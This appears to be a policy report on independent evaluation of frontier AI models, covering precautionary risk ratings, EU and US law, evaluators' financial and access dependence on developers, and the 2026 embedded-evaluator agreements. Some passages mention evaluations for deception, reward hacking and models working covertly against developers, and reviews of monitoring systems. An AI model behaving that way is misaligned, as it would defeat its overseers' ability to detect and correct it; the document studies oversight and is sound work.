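On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence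 as one reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Further evaluations led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI had therefore accepted some of the consequences of a Critical rating 25 days before it was confident that the rating was right.

These cases show that a developer can act on this default, but they are weak evidence that it would do so reliably. OpenAI decided for itself that the uncertainty was serious enough. In Astra's case, it already had strong signs of the capability, whereas the default matters most when a short search has found nothing. Developers' written rules also leave them a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A developer that decides when testing is finished could also satisfy the default by setting an easy standard,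 so someone else should set that standard.

A developer that accepts a High rating as a precaution, without finishing its tests, may have no further reason to find out whether the model is Critical. The precautionary default should therefore apply to each level separately. That would be expensive if every modest model needed 44 days of testing to avoid the top rating, so evaluators would need quick tests to rule out the higher levels for models that are clearly far below them.

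The default also works badly if the safeguards cost less than the tests, because the developer would accept the rating and nobody would learn what the model could do. If the model could do more than the rating assumed, the safeguards might be too weak.

### What the law gives evaluators

Of the laws considered here, the EU's AI Act gives a public authority the strongest powers. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or when the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

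These powers belong to the Commission. An evaluator that a developer brings in under the EU's Code of Practice gets access and time, on the terms described in the previous section, but has no right to stop a release. A developer also does not need the Commission's approval before putting a model on the market.

American law has so far focused on who may evaluate models and how often. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the state laws and federal proposals. In these laws, an independent verification organisation is a body officially recognised as a qualified and independent evaluator.

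| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | The state recognises qualified evaluators, but developers don't have to use them |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Federally licensed evaluators would assess large developers every six months |

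The Illinois law comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny of every large developer. But the developer hires the auditor, whose job is to check whether it has complied with the law rather than to search new models for dangerous capabilities before release. California's law could make it easier to find a competent evaluator, but it doesn't require developers to use one.

The federal bill would require evaluators to verify every six months that developers are mitigating catastrophic risks. That is twice as often as the Illinois audits, but still slow compared with the 25 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its Critical rating. A developer could train and release a model between two assessments. Requiring an assessment of each major new model would address this better than a fixed schedule alone.

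The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could give an evaluator someone to escalate findings to. But the Accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, so a company that signed it could still release a model over the auditor's objections.

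### Would a finder with a veto delay too much?

Someone who earns money by finding danger, and doesn't share in the benefits of a release, may hold up a useful model for too long. Henry and Ottaviani's results partly support this objection. Their approver ignores the cost of research and the company's profits, so she asks for more evidence than is best for society. When research is expensive enough or delay is harmful enough, society does better if the company controls the research and asks for approval once. Delay may be particularly harmful in AI, where new models soon replace old ones. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 44-day wait takes up about a quarter of that time.

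How much the approver's bias matters depends on the harm at stake. Suppose releasing a safe model is worth 1 unit to the public and 1 to the developer, while releasing a dangerous one still earns the developer 1 but does the public 2 units of harm. An approver who considers only the public will want to be at least 67% sure that the model is safe. An approver who also counts the developer's profit will accept 33%. In the running example, the first would want seven days of testing and the second would release the model without any.

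Now suppose that the harm to the public from a dangerous model is 100. The approver wants to be 99% sure that the model is safe and would ask for 44 days of testing, while someone who counts the profit wants to be 98% sure and would ask for 38. Neither figure accounts for the expense of testing or the losses from delay. The objection is therefore strongest for moderate harms and weaker for the catastrophic ones that these tests are mostly about.

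A finder's pay also affects how long it would use a veto. The finder in the earlier example, who pays its own costs and earns $100,000 only if it succeeds, would give up after 14 days without a find. A finder paid by the day could continue much longer. Either might also demand payment from the developer to lift the veto. It would therefore be safer to let the finder continue searching for a limited time and leave the release decision to someone who must also consider the benefits. For example, a finder could delay a release for ten days, and only a regulator could extend the delay.

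Public authorities with the power to refuse permission sometimes use it sparingly. According to figures cited by Henry and Ottaviani, the FDA received 1,410 applications in 2013 to begin testing new drugs on people. It put 8.9% of them on hold and eventually allowed about half of those to go ahead. This offers some reassurance that a regulator with established standards won't overuse such a power, but less that a paid finder won't.

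Their model also treats approval as irreversible. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can give it to a small group of customers with strong safeguards while testing continues, and withdraw it if the evaluators find something. This would make a long search much less burdensome. It wouldn't help with a model that people can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

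## When the developer chooses, pays and admits the evaluator

An evaluator with the right to continue testing may still decide to stop. Most outside evaluators work at a developer's invitation, and one who keeps asking awkward questions could lose a fee, a future invitation or permission to publish. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms whether it pays its evaluators or only gives them access.

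### How dependence shortens a search

A developer that picks its own evaluator can end up with a lenient one without asking for leniency. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and the developer can choose between three honest evaluators. If the model has the capability, the evaluators have a 5%, 10% and 20% chance of finding it each day, so in ten days they would miss it 60%, 35% and 11% of the time. The developer may prefer whichever team caused the fewest delays last time, which is likely to be the weakest. If the weakest team finds nothing in ten days, there is still a 37% chance that the model has the capability. A reader who assumed that the developer had hired the middle team would put the chance at 26%.

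Evaluators who hope to be invited back also have something to lose by finding a danger. In the earlier example, a $100,000 reward keeps a finder searching for 14 days. Suppose that future work with the same developer is worth $250,000 to the finder, and that a serious finding makes the developer 20 percentage points less likely to invite it back. The finding then costs the finder $50,000 on average, so without a reward it would be better off finding nothing. With the $100,000 reward, the finder's net gain is halved, and the finder gives up after four days, when there is still a 40% chance that the capability is there.

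Fees give the evaluator more to lose. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an evaluator that specialises in those models might get half its income from a single developer.

A developer that controls publication can remove a finding after the search, and evaluators will anticipate this. A nonprofit that relies on its publications for donations and reputation has little reason to spend three weeks on a question if it expects the developer to remove the answer.

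Individual evaluators may also hope for a job with the developer, which can usually pay much more than a nonprofit. That hope might make them reluctant to embarrass the developer. It might also make them search harder, since a clever finding can impress a future employer. People do move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni led the 2024 proposal on red-team pay described earlier while at the evaluator Apollo Research, and he later worked at OpenAI. He has since become a public critic of OpenAI, so evaluators who take a job with a developer don't necessarily stay loyal to it.

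### Money from elsewhere, access from the developer

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still need its permission to examine a model. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and free tokens. METR could probably buy the tokens itself, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would cover the computing for more than 170 investigations like the one into the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't entitle METR to see an unreleased model.

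METR lists most of its assessments as partnerships with the developer. The exceptions are its tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which it ran without any company's involvement. Anyone can download those models, so METR didn't need permission to test them.

METR and Redwood Research have described how the need for access affected their report on the Hugging Face attack. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, they say that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information. But they also say that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced their decisions in drafting,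 editing and redacting. They wanted to keep future investigations possible, not to protect a fee. That motive is respectable, but it pushes in the same direction as a commercial one.

Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. The effect is hard to measure because a developer can benefit from evaluators' caution without threatening anyone, and the evaluators may not know how much they have held back.

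Unpaid evaluators can still negotiate better terms. In June 2026, OpenAI could suggest changes to METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol and stop its publication by refusing approval. By September, when METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic therefore could not stop publication by refusing approval.

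### When auditors stopped working for the factory

The best evidence on what happens when auditors no longer depend on the people they audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many polluting factories to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions. Normally, the factory chooses and pays the firm. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

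In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. The auditors' fee came from a central pool and was fixed at a level high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot and dust), and many of their readings fell just below the limit. The re-checks found that 59% of factories exceeded it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

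The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, in which somebody else chose them, paid them and checked their work. The old system's false reports therefore can't all have come from a few bad firms.

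Nobody can tell from the experiment which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and re-checks all began together. Paying auditors for accuracy began a year later, but its effect is also hard to isolate, because by then auditors had already spent a year learning that the re-checks were real. A government that set up a central fund for AI evaluators without re-checking their work might get much less than the 80% improvement.

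The comparison with AI is also weaker because a failed search is harder to check than a measurement. An engineer can re-measure a chimney and show that the first reading was wrong, but a second team of AI evaluators who also find nothing may have missed the capability for the same reason as the first. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors report less truthfully when they depend on the firms they audit, but weaker evidence that independent evaluators would search more deeply. Planting capabilities in some models, as described earlier, would allow a check closer to re-measuring a chimney, because the sponsor would know what the evaluators should find.

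Credit ratings provide a cleaner, though not randomised, test of the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. Standard & Poor's raised its ratings after making the same switch, which closed the gap. It did so only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those with high expected fees. The increase happened even though both agencies had valuable reputations to protect.

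### Who gets to edit the report

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's position seemed to have changed in its talks with some evaluators.

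Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

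These replies resolve only part of the dispute. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports. OpenAI's position depends on what counts as confidential, and information that a company considers a trade secret may also be evidence that its model is dangerous. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from including confidential information in a report without the developer's consent.

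The companies were also considering ways to stop evaluators from taking secrets to rivals. One was to have the developer's own employees watch embedded teams. This might protect trade secrets, but staff would be less likely to tell an evaluator about a problem while a colleague was listening. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations, each would depend on one developer for access instead of several, and would have more to lose from a quarrel with it.

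More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The one-page White House Accord had called for independent evaluation that month, but it left the terms to the companies and whoever they invited.

### The 2026 agreements

The agreements that followed differ so much that the term "embedded evaluator" says little about what somebody can do.

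| Agreement | People and time | Publication | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | METR takes no payment |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | A review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Unclear |
| Anthropic and Accenture's Faculty | Still at an early stage in October | More limited rights than METR's | Anthropic pays Accenture |
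| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear |
| OpenAI and METR | A study of one very large training run, with a test of monitoring planned | OpenAI redacts confidential information | METR takes no payment |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Unpaid; OpenAI covers the computing |
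| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers who study models' internal workings; length unclear | Goodfire publishes some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

METR has the broadest access of any evaluator in the table, through its agreement with Anthropic. Six of its researchers have company laptops and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. According to Reuters, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Not seeing the architecture could matter if a design change affected how easily people could read the model's reasoning.

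Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place inspectors permanently in large banks. The working conditions may be similar, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or refuse them.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

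It is sensible to give newcomers less access until they have shown they can protect secrets. But SecureBio is in much the same position as the finder who hopes for another invitation, because Anthropic will decide whether to promote it after reading its review. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by publishing the criteria for promotion in advance and letting someone with no stake in the review's conclusions make the decision.

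Faculty has a different conflict of interest. Its work is due to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic will pay Accenture, Faculty's parent company, directly for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In their letter, the evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Since 2002, American law has similarly barred accountants from selling many consulting services to companies they audit. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Faculty could help build that trust by publishing the value of Accenture's other work with Anthropic.

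OpenAI's agreements cover narrower questions. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect it if they did. Zvi quotes an unusual restriction on what Apollo can publish. Apollo can report what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI hold back tips that evaluators can't verify from documents.

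METR has more freedom to search at OpenAI. It will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities and designing its own experiments, including attempts to elicit bad behaviour. It can also test saved versions of the model from different points in training. But according to the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as employees studying similar questions.

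Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms one evaluator works under. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and can also use some of its own. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

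The most serious restriction is that Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. Such a model may be more capable than anything on sale, so the public could see results for the safer models but not the most worrying ones. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes. That is much better than leaving the findings with the team that built the model, but the committee is still part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

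Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report without knowing how much access it will get for the next one.

Goodfire's role looks the least like an outside audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which Zvi thinks resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that money isn't the company's only motive. But the hope of such an offer would give evaluators a much stronger reason to please a developer than any fee in the earlier examples would.

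### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who can tell them where to look. In early October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the researchers Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's response to it.

In its first statement, OpenAI accused three employees it had fired of handling sensitive information outside company procedures (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Some of this involved work with an outside evaluator.

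KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes posts in which the researchers gave a different account. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any company intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. Korbak said OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had failed to get the IT department to remove it.

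OpenAI rejected this. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It also told reporters that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations weren't limited to their work with an outside evaluator.

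Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they haven't seen it. Whoever is right, employees who believe Korbak's account will be careful about talking to METR, and even those who believe OpenAI's may be careful unless the company explains clearly what staff are allowed to share. The researchers said their former colleagues had already become more cautious, though the researchers, as aggrieved former employees, aren't neutral witnesses.

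Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. But OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four evaluators it announced in November. OpenAI had also promised on 9 October to embed outside assessors, and it did so within six weeks. The dispute was then about how much access the assessors would have.

### Whether the access is "employee-like"

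OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues propose a fairly precise standard for this, that embedded evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers.

By that standard, the critics seem to be right about OpenAI's agreements. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company if anyone else approaches Apollo, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and complained that none could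 read the company's Slack messages, where they might learn what staff were worried about.

Korbak said the terms showed that Altman had overpromised and that OpenAI wanted to abandon the promise quietly. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of the investigation and had set different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Korbak has his own dispute with OpenAI, but the main factual claims of both match the evaluators' published terms.

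OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. ITPro quotes OpenAI's list of what evaluators can be given access to, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, although each evaluator gets only what OpenAI thinks its task requires.

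Narrow access may be enough for a narrow question. Goodfire doesn't need to read Slack to study a model's internal activity. But an evaluator looking for dangers that OpenAI hasn't thought of can't know in advance which employee or document will be useful. If it has to ask OpenAI for each one, it will tend to investigate what OpenAI already knows about. Similarly, Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

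### Few results so far

On 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and the other on risks from automated research. Both came out within three weeks of the announcement that METR had staff inside Anthropic. But METR had reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk reports without that arrangement, so the timing alone doesn't show what the extra access added.

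None of OpenAI's four evaluators appears to have published a report under the November agreements by the end of that month, and Transluce wasn't due to start until December. But METR and Redwood published a critical review of OpenAI's monitoring systems in October, soon after the dismissals, so OpenAI can evidently tolerate some bad news. A better test will come when an evaluator finds something that could delay a valuable product.

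### Reducing the dependence

A pooled fund would be the most direct way to stop developers from paying their own evaluators. Developers would contribute according to their size, and somebody else would use the money to hire evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess without burdening taxpayers, and a compulsory levy could achieve both. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked a report could stop paying. Developers would also have a strong incentive to lobby whoever distributes the fund to hire evaluators they found easy to work with.

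METR needs a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. A fund wouldn't provide that, and METR already has enough money to refuse payment. The law required Gujarat's factories to accept an audit, so the researchers could change who carried it out. Experts appointed by the European Commission under the AI Act would similarly have less reason to fear that a developer won't invite them back.

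Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. It would also weaken evaluators' incentive to please developers, because their chance of getting the next job wouldn't depend on what they found in the last one. In a lottery among five qualified evaluators, each would have a 20% chance of being assigned to a given developer, however unwelcome its previous report had been.

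AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than Gujarat had auditors, and they aren't interchangeable. A lottery among all of them could assign Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, to assess biological weapons risks. Drawing lots within each speciality would be more practical, but some specialities might have only one or two teams with enough experience. A public body could choose the evaluators instead. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five organisations for a pilot, in which they will assess AI systems against state standards.

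Even a good system of random assignment may be hard to enact. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain complex securities, so that sellers couldn't choose their own. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the system.

Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets. These would also make a job with the developer less tempting, but their effect on an evaluator's independence might be modest. Suppose a job at the developer would pay an evaluator $500,000 a year more for the next five years, and a damaging report would reduce the chance of getting it by ten percentage points. The report would cost the evaluator $250,000 on average. A one-year wait would reduce this to $200,000. A much longer wait would do more, but good researchers might then refuse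 to become evaluators. It might be better to also bar a developer from recruiting from a team that is assessing it.

The easiest remedy is to let evaluators publish what the developer withheld, or at least say that it withheld something. Readers of a safety report, like the regulator described earlier, can then assume the worst about what is missing. If METR says it disagrees with Anthropic's decision to remove a paragraph, readers will suspect the paragraph was important, which gives Anthropic a reason to leave it in. Transluce's promise to list the requests OpenAI refused should have a similar effect.

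This works less well if every report contains redactions, because readers would get used to them and couldn't tell important ones from routine ones. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators say whether each redaction is material to their conclusions. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months, and developers to publish replies saying which recommendations they will adopt. Having to reply publicly would make it harder for a developer to withhold or ignore a finding.

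If some material really is too sensitive to publish, an outside body could read the full version and judge whether the redactions were justified. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have Transluce's full report, but a government institute such as AISI would be a more independent judge. Setting a date after which the evaluator could publish would also help, since many trade secrets in AI lose their value within a year or two.

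### Who gains by finding something

None of these agreements appears to pay an evaluator more for finding a danger. METR and Transluce receive nothing from the developers, whatever they find. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly, but neither company has announced a bonus for findings. The agreements mostly protect evaluators who want to report bad news, rather than giving them a reason to look for it.

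Most of the work isn't a search for dangerous capabilities either. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. SecureBio's review and METR's work on automated research come closer, but reviewing a developer's risk report mainly tests the developer's reasoning. The agreements also don't appear to let any evaluator delay a release to finish its work.

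The evaluators do have other reasons to search. METR's staff presumably work there because they are worried about AI, and METR's reputation can act as the hidden bounty described earlier. But METR also has a reason to protect its access, and both incentives may be strongest when a finding is serious, because a finding that would make an evaluator famous is also the kind most likely to make a developer regret inviting it.

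An outside sponsor could try to offset the risk of losing access by offering a larger reward. The finder who stood to lose $50,000 in future work would search for the full 14 days again if the sponsor raised the reward from $100,000 to $150,000. Since the finder succeeds about 39% of the time, this would add roughly $19,000 to the average cost of a search. A sponsor could afford that, but $50,000 is a very low estimate of what an organisation like METR would lose if the main developers stopped letting it in. A legal right of access would probably be worth more to an evaluator that can't work without those developers than any bonus a sponsor could offer.
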